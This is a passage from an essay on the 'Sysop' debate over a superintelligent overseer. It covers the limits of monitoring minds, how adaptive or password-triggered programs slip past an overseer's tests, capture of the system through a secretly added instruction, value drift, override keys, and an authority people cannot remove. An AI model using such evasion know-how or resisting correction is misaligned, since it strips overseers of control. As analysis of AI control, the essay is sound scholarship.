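Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, imagined a world where this happens in *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992). AIs and uploads trade their work for memory and computing time, and those that produce too little eventually shrink and disappear, or merge with others, without anyone attacking them. He expected humans to do badly. He compared an upload who kept a simulated body to someone in a deep-sea diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. To keep up, she might replace her senses and then her ways of thinking with software bought from the AIs, until nothing human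 remained.

A year later, Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, divided the future into a tame Earth and a wild frontier. On Earth, robot companies have laws built into their minds. "Police" clauses make them act together against outlaws, and anti-trust clauses make any company that grows too large split into competitors. Humans may improve themselves within broad limits. Anyone who wants to go further must give up their legal status as a human, including police protection and the right to live on Earth, but receives a payment large enough to set up a home in space.

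Out there, these ex-humans meet robot companies that have lost their connection with Earth. Moravec calls both groups "Exes". They redesign themselves freely and form an ecology. Some defend territory near a planet, others leave for the stars, and parasites evolve, many of them from parts of larger beings. An Ex that fails to keep up with its neighbours is "likely to be eaten", and its matter, energy and useful thoughts then serve another's goals. Moravec thought this might routinely happen to humans who leave Earth too late. A few might escape, like newly hatched turtles scrambling to the sea under hungry birds. Others might negotiate in advance the terms on which a stronger mind would absorb them.

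Moravec still expected little open warfare because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces", as Elon University quotes him. Exes could also remember billions of others and would live indefinitely, so a cheat would struggle to outlive a bad reputation. A post on the Foresight Institute's website credits his earlier book *Mind Children* with an early version of Brin's argument about many minds checking one another. It adds that AIs need not be grateful or kind, because the advantages of belonging to a civilisation would make it their only rational choice.

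These considerations protect minds that can fight back or offer something in trade. A slow newcomer from Earth may be unable to do either. Eating it would take little energy and might not hurt the eater's reputation among its equals, just as farmers can slaughter animals without losing the respect of other farmers.

Even friendly partners can lose their independence. Morris (2025), in *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, argues that humans cannot contain an advanced AI and should negotiate with it as partners who adapt to each other. Morris cites precedents in which such partners gave up dominance for a changing equilibrium. But Miller and Drexler note that some partnerships in nature become so close that biologists regard the result as a single organism. One of their examples is the animal cell and its mitochondria, which descend from free-living bacteria and can no longer live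 alone. An upload whose partner absorbed her in this way might contribute to a flourishing system but never again make her own choices.

### What an ecology protects

Moravec's frontier could thrive as an ecology even as nearly all its original inhabitants die out. Suppose it contains 10,000 kinds of mind, and each year one in a hundred is eaten and replaced by a new kind. The number of kinds never falls, and the new ones may be cleverer and more beautiful than the old. But half of the original kinds disappear within 69 years, and only about 66 remain after 500 years. Beings who could have lived for ever would last a century on average, not much longer than people do now.

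The central objection to the ecological model is that an ecology can thrive while strong minds kill, enslave and coerce weak ones, which is the problem the model was supposed to solve. Someone who values the continued existence of intelligent life above everything else could accept that, but the model offers very little to a particular person who wants to stay alive and free.

Atkins would not have accepted even a small part of these losses. He told Sandberg that he would dislike a technological catastrophe that killed only 100,000 people. He wrote that he was waiting to hear alternatives to the Sysop, and that gambling did not count as one. Humanity had survived the nuclear age so far, but he saw no reason to assume that it would survive six billion individuals with far greater powers. Although the Sysop is also a gamble, since everything depends on one design, it would protect each person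 if it worked. In Sandberg's ecology, people would keep dying even if it worked as he intended.

Sandberg had argued in his first message that an overseer might run into a danger it could not handle, and that everyone might then die because it had not allowed the dispersal and freedom that could have saved "at least some". Atkins thought a Sysop in trouble would warn everyone it could. A warning would help only if the people who received it had somewhere to go and some means of defending themselves.

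Dispersal can protect a civilisation without making its individual members any safer. If a single settlement has a 10 per cent chance of destruction each century, ten independent settlements with the same risk have only one chance in ten billion of all being destroyed in the same century. But each inhabitant still has a 10 per cent chance of dying in that century.

An upload could improve her chances of survival by keeping a copy in each settlement, if she regards any of the copies as herself. For her, a system that guarantees only some survivors might be safe enough. That system would not protect unmodified humans, or uploads too poor to pay for the extra memory. Copies also would not protect her freedom, because an enemy who wants to enslave or torture her needs to capture only one, and every copy she makes to avoid death gives him another target.

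Dispersal also comes too late for the first dangerous technologies. On the day of the September 11 attacks, less than six weeks after his exchange with Atkins, Sandberg (2001) warned in *Problem of destruction* that the amount of destruction one person can cause was growing with technology. "We can't scatter into space yet," he wrote. He saw no good solution, but thought it would help to make people traceable and accountable, provided that some self-enforcing structure prevented abuse, perhaps encrypted legal contracts spread over many computers. People would have to design common rules in advance, not just wait for countermeasures to emerge.

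Sandberg returned to the subject in August 2002, during the list's discussion of a nuclear attack on Manhattan. He called "sysop shields" a single point of failure and preferred many imperfect barriers. If each of ten barriers stops nine attacks in ten, he calculated, only one attack in ten billion gets past them all. He assumed that a barrier's cost is inversely proportional to its chance of failure. The ten barriers would then cost 100 units in total, while a single barrier as reliable as all ten combined would cost ten billion.

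This calculation treats the barriers as independent. If one attack in a thousand exploits a weakness that they all share, the risk is about one in a thousand, ten million times higher. Variety helps because barriers that different people design for different reasons are less likely to share a weakness than barriers built by a single authority.

Yudkowsky (2002) called the argument "specious", because a superintelligence's defence could have just as many parts, even if humans saw it as one thing. Sandberg agreed that a superintelligence would use several layers, but he was concerned with defences that humans could build and maintain to reach the age of superintelligence reasonably safely. Atkins then asked what the layers would consist of against a suitcase bomb or a designed disease. He said governments had not yet worked out how to stop attacks with passenger jets, a forty-year-old technology,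 and wondered why anyone expected them to get ahead of newer weapons. An ecology has no special solution to this problem, because it leaves each defence to whoever gains by building it, and very few people would pay for a cure for a disease that does not exist yet.

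## Can an overseer keep watch over minds as complex as its own?

To protect people from suitcase bombs and designed diseases, a Sysop would have to recognise an attack before it succeeded, even if the attacker was almost as clever as the Sysop. In his August 2001 message, Sandberg gave three reasons to doubt that it could.

He expected the Sysop to meet possible threats that no finite computer could classify as dangerous or harmless. The Sysop would then have to either confine everyone to the few technologies and cultures it understood or allow risks it could not assess. He called this a "Gödel-like trap", after the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent and usable set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some questions about numbers unanswered.

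His second reason came from an old criticism of enlightened despots. Such a ruler needs accurate information about what everybody wants, which no human can have. A superintelligent ruler would have to handle about as much information as the whole society processes, so it would be a large part of that society and would need watching too. The third reason follows from the second. Whenever anything else in society became more complex, the Sysop would have to grow as well. Unless it limited growth, everyone would end up living inside an ever larger system that spent most of its resources monitoring itself.

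Atkins asked for an example of an undecidable threat. He thought the Sysop could find out what anything no bigger than itself does by simulating it. It would need to be only as intelligent as the most complex mind in its territory, not as large as all the minds together. After analysing something new, it would keep the "recipe", and it might spread copies of itself as its territory grew. He expected the cost of running it to stay fairly steady, like the cost of electricity or government today.

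### Threats that no program can recognise

An example of the kind Atkins wanted takes only a few lines of code. Mathematicians believe, but have not proved, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose an upload writes a program that tests the even numbers in order and releases a plague if it finds an exception. The Sysop is vastly bigger than this program and can easily simulate it. But after simulating a trillion steps, the Sysop knows only that the program has not released a plague yet.

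Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, use a similar trick to prove that no general test for harm exists. They take any program that is harmless in itself and add an instruction to harm humans when it finishes. The new program does harm only if the old one stops. A perfect test for harm would therefore also reveal which programs stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program. Rice's theorem extends the result to any feature of what programs do, rather than how they are written. If some programs have the feature and others lack it, no method can correctly sort all programs into the two groups.

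It may still be possible to understand any particular program. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. The record holder with five internal states runs for 47,176,870 steps. In 2016, about 40 other programs of that size seemed to run for ever, but nobody had proved it. An online group of volunteers settled them all in 2024.

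Real computers also have limited memory, so any program running without outside input must eventually stop or return to an earlier state. A large enough Sysop could in principle check every state. But 300 bits of memory have more possible states than the observable universe has atoms, and an upload would need far more than 300 bits. Most of the threats Sandberg calls undecidable would therefore be decidable in principle, but deciding them would take too long to be much use to the Sysop.

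The Sysop could instead allow only minds that it can check. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that nobody can test arbitrary AIs, and recommend building AIs whose design guarantees that they finish in a limited number of steps. A Sysop might similarly demand a proof of harmlessness from each new mind. It would then turn away some harmless minds because nobody could find a proof, which is the restriction Sandberg predicted.

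The Sysop's checks would be hardest on minds that rewrite themselves. The preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) proves under broad assumptions that no general method can determine whether a safe system will still be safe after it next changes itself. The Sysop would therefore have to check every revision separately. If a check takes an hour and a mind needs one minute to prepare each revision, the mind will spend 98 per cent of its time waiting.

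### Waiting for the forbidden act

A guard that can stop a program just before the program breaks a rule doesn't have to predict what the program will do. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied guards that watch a program step by step and halt it when its next step would break a rule. One of his examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. To enforce it, the guard only has to record whether the program has read a file, and doesn't need information about the program's purpose.

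*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) connects enforcement with Turing's result. No method can tell in advance whether an arbitrary program will ever commit a forbidden act, but a guard can still enforce the ban by stepping in when the act is about to happen. The guard could let the upload's program test even numbers forever, and block the release of the plague if the program ever found an exception.

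This answers much of Sandberg's first objection, and it is how Yudkowsky's Sysop would stop the man with the laser. But Schneider showed that such guards can enforce only rules that forbid some definite bad thing, where a finite record is enough to show a violation.

A guard that can only halt minds cannot make them act. Schneider's guard can stop a seller from doing other business after a customer has paid, but the seller may still do nothing. A Sysop could stop a parent from deleting an uploaded child in the same way, but if the parent stops supplying the child with computing power, halting the parent doesn't help. The guard can't ensure that the power arrives within an hour either, because time keeps passing after the parent is halted. A Sysop could supply the power itself, but it would then be deciding what people owe one another and whose property to use.

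An overseer would also have trouble detecting leaks. Suppose a mind has seen your private memories and reveals one of them to an accomplice by trading on Tuesday rather than Wednesday. The trade is legal, and a guard could recognise the leak only by knowing what the mind would have done if it had never seen the memory. Hamlen and colleagues describe how to protect a secret file by altering a program beforehand so that it sees a directory without the file. A Sysop could hide dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a plague, in the same way, but it would have much more trouble once somebody had learned it.

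The guard must also act while it can still prevent the harm. It can refuse to open a flask of poison gas, but it cannot recover the gas once it is released. Nudging an asteroid onto a path that will hit a city in thirty years may look like ordinary mining, so the guard has to calculate the orbit, which is still much easier than predicting a mind.

Schneider added that, in practice, the guard's designers must list every way of committing the forbidden act, and the program must not be able to tamper with the guard. Some rules also require a memory that grows with the length of the record, although he thought real security rules rarely need much. A Sysop that controlled all matter could meet these conditions better than any present guard, if it could recognise the forbidden act.

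Torture inside a polis may be the hardest act to recognise. The same additions and multiplications could be part of a weather forecast or a suffering mind, so the Sysop would have to understand the whole computation rather than look for one forbidden step. A guard that checks each step separately is therefore better suited to stopping the aggressor than the torturers Yudkowsky describes.

### How much the overseer has to know

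A thousand minds can form 499,500 pairs and more than 10³⁰⁰ groups of all sizes. Any of these groups could be a conspiracy, and no overseer could investigate them all. But conspirators must eventually act, and to build a bomb, for example, they need a machine to assemble the parts. A guard that controls the machine can refuse to assemble them without knowing who is in the plot. The guard's work therefore grows with the number of actions rather than the number of possible plots.

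Some harms come from combinations of harmless acts. Two safe chemicals may make a poison when mixed, so the guard has to watch the places where they could come together. It is harder to deal with a thousand minds who ruin a rival by refusing to trade with her, since each may be acting within its rights.

Whether the Sysop becomes the monster Sandberg described depends on how fast its monitoring work grows with the number of minds. Suppose every mind uses one unit of computing power and the Sysop needs a thousandth of a unit to check each pair of minds for dangerous interactions. With 1,000 minds, the Sysop uses about 500 units, or a third of the total. With 10,000 minds, it uses about 50,000 units, or five-sixths. If it instead needs a tenth of a unit for each mind, its share stays at about 9 per cent regardless of the number of minds, as Atkins expected. Neither Sandberg nor Atkins estimated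 which case was more likely.

Sandberg's point about despots resembles the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument against central planning. Hayek argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances. Prices let these people coordinate without anyone collecting what they know. Scattered knowledge is a serious problem for a Sysop that tries to give everyone what they want. A Sysop that only protects people and their property needs to know much less, just as a lock works whatever its owner keeps in the house. Hayek himself thought that governments should enforce general rules.

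Even protection requires some of this scattered knowledge. A surgeon and an attacker may make the same cut, and only the patient's consent makes the surgeon's legal. People could record their permissions in advance, as in capability-based security, so that the Sysop would only have to check the record. But someone may have given permission because of a threat or a lie. To distinguish a lie from a persuasive argument, the Sysop might have to understand both minds very well.

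### Keeping up with the strongest mind

Two of Atkins's replies can conflict, because every copy of the Sysop may have to match the strongest mind it could meet. Suppose a society has a million minds that each use one unit of computing power, and one mind that uses 1,000. If the Sysop provides one copy as powerful as that mind for every 10,000 minds, the hundred copies use 100,000 units, about a tenth of what the society's minds use. If the strongest mind grows tenfold, the copies must too, and they will use about as much as all the society's minds combined.

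The Sysop could save resources by using simple guards that call a stronger copy when something puzzles them. It could also forbid the strongest mind from growing further. This would restrict one person and not the million others, but it would still limit growth.

Stored recipes help with situations that recur, but an intelligent attacker will try to produce something new. Gumbau Mezquita constructs a series of programs that defeat an overseer that adds one test at a time. Each version passes all the tests so far and misbehaves on everything else. This works only if the attacker knows which tests are coming. If the overseer chooses its tests secretly and at random, 460 tests have a 99 per cent chance of catching a program that misbehaves on one input in a hundred, but they will almost certainly miss a program that misbehaves only when given a secret password.

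Gumbau Mezquita also argues that an overseer able to check any general mind must be a general mind too, so a second overseer would have to certify the first, a third the second, and so on. The result rules out a permanent guarantee for an overseer that keeps changing itself, but Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that it doesn't show that any particular overseer will fail.

In a message that Bone quoted in December 2001, Atkins wrote that preventing 99.999 per cent of bad events would be a worthy goal, and that even 10 per cent would be worth having. Atkins expected a Sysop in trouble to give warnings. Bone replied that even timely warnings would require very detailed simulation, and that physics limits how accurate a simulation can be.

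Preventing most accidents and ordinary crimes is clearly worthwhile, but preventing most attempts to destroy everybody is not enough. Suppose six people a year try, and a Sysop stops all but one attempt in 100,000. It will fail about once in 17,000 years. If the population and the number of attempts both grow a thousandfold, it will fail about once in 17 years. To keep people equally safe, the Sysop must become more reliable as society grows, even if each mind stays the same. Attackers will also search for whatever it tends to miss.

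### Guards at a distance

Light takes more than four years to reach Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, so a question and its answer take more than eight. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a human would experience this as over 8,000 years. Even a message to the Moon and back takes 2.6 seconds, or about 43 minutes for such a mind. Local copies of the Sysop would therefore have to act alone. Atkins seems to have assumed this when he imagined the Sysop "hitching along" in somebody's spaceship.

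In *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, an article for the magazine Nautilus, the philosopher Phil Torres (2018) argues that no authority could keep order between the stars. Torres expects settlers to evolve and redesign themselves into species that can no longer understand or trust one another. Each species would arm itself for defence, and its neighbours would suspect it of planning an attack, a problem that scholars of international relations call the *security dilemma*. Hobbes's solution was a common ruler, but Torres thinks a ruler many light years away would act too late, like police who arrive three weeks after a robbery. A signal takes about 20 years to reach the star Gliese 581, and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80.

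Torres doesn't expect deterrence to work either. There might be billions of species, so a victim might not be able to tell who attacked it and therefore couldn't retaliate. Even a peaceful species may then strike first out of fear. He concludes that settling space could make human extinction more likely. His argument drew on *Dark Skies*, in which the political scientist Daniel Deudney also warns that large-scale expansion into space would increase the risk of catastrophe.

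A guard that travels with the settlers would already be there when a robbery happened. New decisions would take time to reach it, but it could enforce the rules it brought along as quickly as a guard on Earth could enforce them there. If all the guards are faithful, no settlement can attack another, and the security dilemma disappears. But nobody could be allowed to leave without a guard. Neighbouring settlements would also have to trust reports that are years old, and an attacker who had captured a guard could forge them.

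Keeping the guards faithful may be difficult. A guard that never changes will keep its original rules, but the settlers may eventually become clever enough to outwit it, and new recipes from Earth will arrive years late. A guard that keeps learning is more likely to keep up, but its aims might change too. Gumbau Mezquita's result makes this choice harder, because only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be permanently certified as safe. If each guard has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going bad in a century, a civilisation with a thousand settlements has a 63 per cent chance of at least one bad guard in that time.

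The astrophysicist Milan Ćirković answered Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He considers delays of minutes or hours within the Solar System trivial, and compares delays of years or decades to those in ancient empires, especially if people live much longer. He argues that only delays of millennia or more would have the effects Torres fears. But Roman governors were usually only weeks or months away from Rome, and some still rebelled. And for minds that think a thousand times faster than we do, a delay of a few years would feel like millennia.

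Ćirković has a better argument about attack and defence. Invaders must bring everything with them across interstellar space, while the defenders can use the resources of a whole planetary system and destroy whatever the invaders came to take. The invaders could also exploit billions of undefended stars instead. This makes plunder a poor reason for war, but the frightened species in Torres's argument wants to remove a threat, and a few very fast projectiles might be enough for that.

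Ćirković also expects minds that no longer evolve by natural selection to stop being aggressive. Bostrom's competing uploads give a reason to doubt this, since selection continues among minds that copy themselves at different rates. Ćirković is more convincing when he points out that posthumans would also diverge on Earth, where their enemies would be much closer. If diversity leads to war, staying on Earth will not prevent it, and Torres's argument would also justify suppressing diversity there.

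How much damage one bad guard could do depends partly on whether any weapon works across interstellar distances. Torres mentions speculation that a powerful particle accelerator might make empty space collapse, with the destruction spreading at the speed of light. Ćirković regards this as pure speculation. He also calculates that scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take as much energy as turning more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy. If no such weapon is possible, people on Earth have less to fear from a settlement that escapes the Sysop's control. But the settlement's inhabitants would still be years away from help if their rulers began to torture them.

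## Can people be free under an authority they cannot remove?

An overseer might recognise every attack and still leave people less free than they want to be. Worley (2001), in *Sysop vs. Liberty*, complained that a Sysop could overrule him even about his own nanomachines and matter. He thought people had to choose between living free at the risk of destruction and living safely in a cage. Yudkowsky replied in the same thread with his Standing Challenge, in which he dared critics to name something concrete that a Sysop would wrongly forbid.

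Some answers involved hurting somebody. Justin Corwin asked whether he could simulate minds of roughly human intelligence for a study in game theory, let most of them come to harm, and then delete them. Yudkowsky replied that Corwin would have to run a simulation too coarse to contain minds with rights of their own. A member called Emlyn objected that nobody knew what a Sysop would forbid. For Yudkowsky, the important question was how far people expected the Sysop to decide such things correctly.

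Fehlinger asked about ways of leaving the Sysop that need not hurt anybody. Could a person split off a private universe and leave for good? Could two friends leave together? Could all the Sysop's clients agree unanimously to abandon it?

Yudkowsky quoted these questions but did not answer them one by one. He wrote that if some catastrophe broke the arrangement, the Sysop would give up its role and people could leave in a lifeboat. He considered such a catastrophe totally implausible. Without one, people could not escape the Sysop by leaving, because, as he had told Corwin, a starship would also consist of matter that the Sysop controlled. Anything the passengers built when they arrived would too. In August Atkins wrote that people could still get rid of the Sysop by convincing it that this was the most Friendly action. Even a unanimous vote would therefore not remove the Sysop unless the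 Sysop was convinced.

A benevolent Sysop has a reason to stop someone from leaving alone, and to stay even if everyone now alive votes to dismiss it. The person who leaves could later create victims and torture them, and such victims would have had no say in the vote. Fehlinger's examples still meet the challenge, because they are concrete and hurt nobody who exists at the time.

### Identical lists

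In the challenge, freedom means the things that nobody will stop a person from doing. A year earlier, Yudkowsky had told den Otter that life inside a Sysop would be no less free than life among separate strongholds, "with freedom measured in terms of available actions".

Such a list leaves out who can change it. Suppose a slave's master lets her go wherever she likes, and a free citizen goes to the same places. Their lists may be identical for their whole lives, but the slave's depends on her master's mood. The challenge excludes this difference because Yudkowsky ruled out intangible qualities such as control.

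Den Otter had drawn a similar distinction between a person who can go everywhere but carries a partial prison in his head and one who may have to stay at home but is master there. He preferred to be master at home because he thought it more dignified and wanted to stay as far as possible from a potential enemy, which he considered wise. Yudkowsky told him to think of the Sysop as an operating system instead.

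Yudkowsky also argued more generally that nobody is in control now, since people depend on quarks and neurons they cannot command. He told sayke that keeping control just means using whichever tool is most likely to work. On this view, depending on a Sysop is like depending on one's own heart, but a heart, unlike a Sysop, can't make plans. Yudkowsky called the difference between a tool and a competing agent "essentially subjective". Yet when sayke asked in the same exchange whether he could be the peacekeeper himself, Yudkowsky refused partly because sayke was an agent and not a tool, so the difference evidently mattered to him when the candidate was human.

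### The pets of kind owners

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) argues that this would be a disaster even if the computers were kind.

Sparrow relies on Philip Pettit, the best-known contemporary republican philosopher. According to Pettit, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in choices open to the other. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the interfering party to follow the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. A tax need not be arbitrary if citizens can challenge it and vote out the government that imposed it. An owner who has never shut the door on a dog still dominates it, because the owner could shut the door at any time and nothing forces the owner to follow the dog's interests.

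Sparrow argues that a Friendly AI, which would presumably interfere only for people's own good, would be a benevolent dictator. He holds that power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can contest its decisions and, in the end, overthrow it. Even an AI that asked people what they wanted, listened to their discussions and then carried out their wishes could stop listening at any time. Because people would know this, they would have good reason to flatter it and would find it harder to make plans.

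Sparrow concludes that people who take superintelligence seriously should reconsider whether to do AI research, though he allows that in some circumstances they should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets. His conclusion is most useful if superintelligence is avoidable. In the world Yudkowsky expected, weak minds would live near much stronger ones with or without a Sysop, and any stronger neighbour who could enslave them at will would dominate them too. To be free in Pettit's sense, the weak minds would need a protector they could control and who could stop such a neighbour.

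### A power that cannot act arbitrarily

Sparrow thinks a guarantee that an AI will never want to act against people's interests is not enough to make them free, because they would still be subject to its wishes, even if those wishes never changed. He admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. In his view, people would be free only if the AI's design made it impossible for it to want to harm them. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine with one would count as an agent.

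This last doubt helps the Sysop's defenders, since something that is not an agent can't dominate anyone. If a laboratory cupboard dispenses any chemical except twelve poisons, and nobody can reprogram it, a chemist who wants one of the twelve has fewer options, but the cupboard does not dominate her. The people who chose the poisons did have power over her, and a republican could complain that nothing forced them to consider her interests, but once they are dead, nobody has that power.

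A Sysop can be like the cupboard only if its rules are equally mechanical. If it must distinguish a surgeon from an attacker, or honest persuasion from a trick, it has to use judgement, and a mind with judgement can be unfair. It would be unable to act arbitrarily only if its judgement had to follow the interests of the people affected, as they see them. Nobody has shown how to build such a mind, or how people could confirm that they had one. The reply to Sparrow therefore works well for an enforcer with a few fixed rules, but weakens as the rules need more interpretation.

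### A small risk over a very long time

Even people who care only about how the Sysop treats them have to consider whether it will change. Den Otter told Yudkowsky that the longer a mind exists, the more opportunities there are for something to go wrong, which he called "pretty much a mathematical certainty".

He gave no rate, but if a Sysop has the same chance of going bad every year, and a bad one stays bad, the risk builds up over the years as it did with each new mind in Yudkowsky's deck of cards. A yearly chance of one in a million becomes 0.1 per cent over a thousand years, 63 per cent over a million and 99.995 per cent over ten million. Bone applied similar reasoning to accidents, writing that nearly everyone would be dead by about the age of 1,200. He overstated the risk, because with the 600-year average lifespan he cited, about 14 per cent would still be alive at that age.

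The danger may also depend on how much the Sysop thinks rather than on how many years pass. A mind that thinks a million times faster than a human does a million years of human thinking in one calendar year. If the Sysop has a one-in-a-million chance of going bad in each of those million years, there is a 63 per cent chance that it goes bad within the calendar year.

Yudkowsky denied that the risk would stay constant. He called the problem finite and expected that a superintelligence would fairly soon finish all the reasoning that bears on its basic goals. Later revisions would be "within the sixth decimal place". If he was right, the total risk could stay limited. For example, if the risk is 1 per cent in the first century and falls by a tenth of its value each century after that, the total never reaches 10 per cent, even over infinite time.

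If the risk falls more slowly, failure can still be certain but so distant that it hardly matters. With a risk of 1 per cent in the first century, a half of 1 per cent in the second, a third of 1 per cent in the third and so on, a Sysop will eventually go bad, but it would take roughly 10³⁰ centuries for the chance to reach one half. So den Otter is right that failure is certain as long as the risk doesn't fall too quickly, but his fear is warranted only if it falls more slowly than in this example, or not at all.

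Fehlinger gave a reason to expect continuing risk. A Sysop must be able to outthink any group of clients that might conspire against it, so if the clients keep growing, it has to keep enhancing itself, possibly forever. Its goals might stay fixed while its abilities grow, but every redesign is another chance to make a mistake.

### Correcting errors

Den Otter suggested building between three and ten Sysops and carrying out only the commands that won a majority vote, as some aircraft do with their main computers. Suppose there are three copies, each with a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong in a given year, and every year the two that agree repair any that differs. The system fails only if two go wrong in the same year. Over a billion years, the chance of failure is about 0.3 per cent, whereas a single copy would almost certainly fail. But if one error in a thousand affects all three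 copies at once, the chance rises to 63 per cent.

Yudkowsky saw no great innovation in using several minds, because a designer could do the same things inside one. This is a fair point about repairing random faults, but neither arrangement lets the people outside correct the Sysop.

The ability to remove a bad authority may be worth more than a very low rate of failure. Suppose an authority that nobody can remove goes bad once in 10,000 years on average. After 10,000 years, there is a 63 per cent chance that it has gone bad, and people will then live under it for ever. If another authority goes bad ten times as often but people always replace it within ten years, they live under a bad authority only about 1 per cent of the time. This comparison assumes that people survive those ten years and that a weaker authority can still stop an aggressor. Yudkowsky would have disputed both assumptions.

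### Capture and permanent tyranny

A Sysop could also be loyal to the wrong people. A programmer might secretly add an instruction to obey her, or officials might take over the project before it finished. Yudkowsky told den Otter that an omniscient AI was no more likely to become corrupt than a robot was to start lusting after human women, but an incorruptible AI could still have a corrupt owner. It would be more useful to a tyrant than human soldiers, who sometimes refuse to shoot.

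In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He repeated the estimate on Econlib (2008). If every later period of a thousand years carried the same risk, the chance of such a government arising within ten thousand years would be about 40 per cent.

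In an earlier summary on Econlib (2005), Caplan argued that a totalitarian regime can last only if it finds successors as committed as its founders. As long as free countries exist, it also has to let those successors learn about the outside world or fall dangerously behind its rivals, but what they learn may weaken their commitment. He therefore thought the great dangers were any technology that solved the problem of succession and political movement towards world government.

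A group that captured a Sysop would avoid both difficulties. An uploaded dictator with enough backups needs no successor, and if the Sysop controls all inhabited space, nobody lives outside its control. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a regime would normally have to dominate a large part of the world, then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. A working Sysop would already have dominance, no competitors and the means to stop a revolt. The group might still quarrel or gradually change its mind, unless its members used the same technology to prevent that.

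Caplan warned that people who turn to world government to prevent catastrophes could help bring about something worse. Suppose a single authority would reduce the risk of extinction from 20 to 5 per cent, but raise the risk of permanent tyranny from 5 to 15 per cent. The authority would be worthwhile only if extinction were at least two-thirds as bad as permanent tyranny. People who agree on these risks may therefore still disagree about whether to create the authority.

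### Moral mistakes that nobody can correct

Suppose well-meaning lawyers had built an enforcer of individual rights in 1700. Many of them would have regarded slaves as property, so the enforcer would have treated a slave's attempt to escape as theft and blocked it. It would still be doing so today, even if it had never malfunctioned and nobody had taken control of it.

Posthumans would raise moral questions that nobody has settled. In answer to the Standing Challenge, Bradbury proposed making a conscious girlfriend who would take herself apart after 24 hours, with a built-in memory of having agreed to it. Yudkowsky thought this was probably child abuse, but he could imagine a woman who had come, without coercion or false beliefs, not to object to her copies being used this way. In that case, he saw nothing wrong with it. A Sysop would have to allow or forbid such things everywhere, and its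 first decision might be permanent.

In March 2000 Yudkowsky believed that minds above a certain level of intelligence could see which moral decisions were objectively correct. If so, a Sysop would correct its own moral mistakes. Den Otter expected a superintelligence to gain only a somewhat deeper understanding of how relative morality is. If he was right, a more intelligent Sysop would not necessarily abandon mistaken values and might just apply them more efficiently. By 2004 Yudkowsky expected to be wrong about at least three in every ten rights. If each right had a three in ten chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a list of ten would be entirely correct only about 3 per cent of the time.

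The measures that prevent drift make this problem worse. Three copies of the 1700 enforcer would vote unanimously to return the slave. Sparrow warns that keeping an AI's motives fixed increases the risk that its idea of people's interests will differ from theirs. But if a Sysop's values can change, they can also change for the worse.

Delay might help. Yudkowsky considered an AI that would upload humanity and then pause before it became able to discover an objective morality. The pause would last a few hours of ordinary time, but the uploads would experience it as about two million years. He thought the idea implausible because the AI would reason that it could find out whether pausing was right after a few more upgrades.

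### Exit, expiry, divided powers and amendment

Emigration restrains ordinary governments partly because they lose taxpayers and soldiers. A Sysop needs neither, so it loses nothing when people leave. It also has to stop anyone who might set up a hell polis. Yudkowsky thought that unmodified biological people could probably live safely without Sysop-controlled matter in their bodies. So a Sysop can most easily let people leave if they are too weak to misuse that freedom.

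An authority with an expiry date ends unless people renew it, so they have to act to keep it rather than to remove it. Fehlinger suggested that a Sysop might stop once all its clients had reached a certain level of development, or even destroy itself so that it could not threaten them. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) discusses the Roman dictators, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency for at most six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and immediately resigned.

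Rost points out that a Roman dictator was not vastly more capable than other Romans, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have suffered if he had refused. None of this has to be true of a Sysop. Its clients would also have a strong reason to renew it, however much they disliked it, because they would know that aggressors might appear the day after it stopped.

Den Otter asked who would monitor the Sysop, and Yudkowsky replied that he had considered a "programmer override" but thought the anxiety caused by planning one would do more harm than leaving it out. An override can correct a bad Sysop, but it also gives its holder power over everyone. Suppose this power is divided among ten keyholders, each with a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupt in a given decade. If any one key is enough, there is nearly a 10 per cent chance that a corrupt person can use the override.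 If six keys are needed, the chance that at least six holders are corrupt is about one in five billion, provided they become corrupt independently. But any five holders can then block a necessary shutdown, and a bad Sysop could try to bribe or deceive all ten at once.

Power could also be divided among several AIs with different goals. Rost thinks this might prevent one failure from bringing down the whole system. A person who understands neither of two superintelligences can still notice when they disagree, but if they agree, she can't tell whether they are right, share a flaw or have made a deal.

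The most direct way to correct moral mistakes in the Sysop's rules would be to let people amend them. But if a simple majority can change the rules, an upload who makes enough copies of itself can outvote everyone else and repeal their protections. If changes must be unanimous, a single slave owner can block abolition. Any rule between these extremes requires deciding first who counts as a voter, and the 1700 enforcer would not have counted slaves.

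Amendments may also steadily expand the authority's powers. Rost expects legislatures to give a successful superintelligence more and more tasks, and people to approve afterwards if it exceeds its powers in an emergency and succeeds. The superintelligence could also argue that problems outside its domain affect those inside it. Constitutional limits and independent courts might slow this process. In the European Union, national parliaments can object to a draft law that deals with matters they could handle themselves. Twelve did so in 2012, and the European Commission withdrew the draft. But the Commission was free to keep the draft, and said it withdrew it because it lacked support among the member governments.

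### Can weaker minds check a stronger one?

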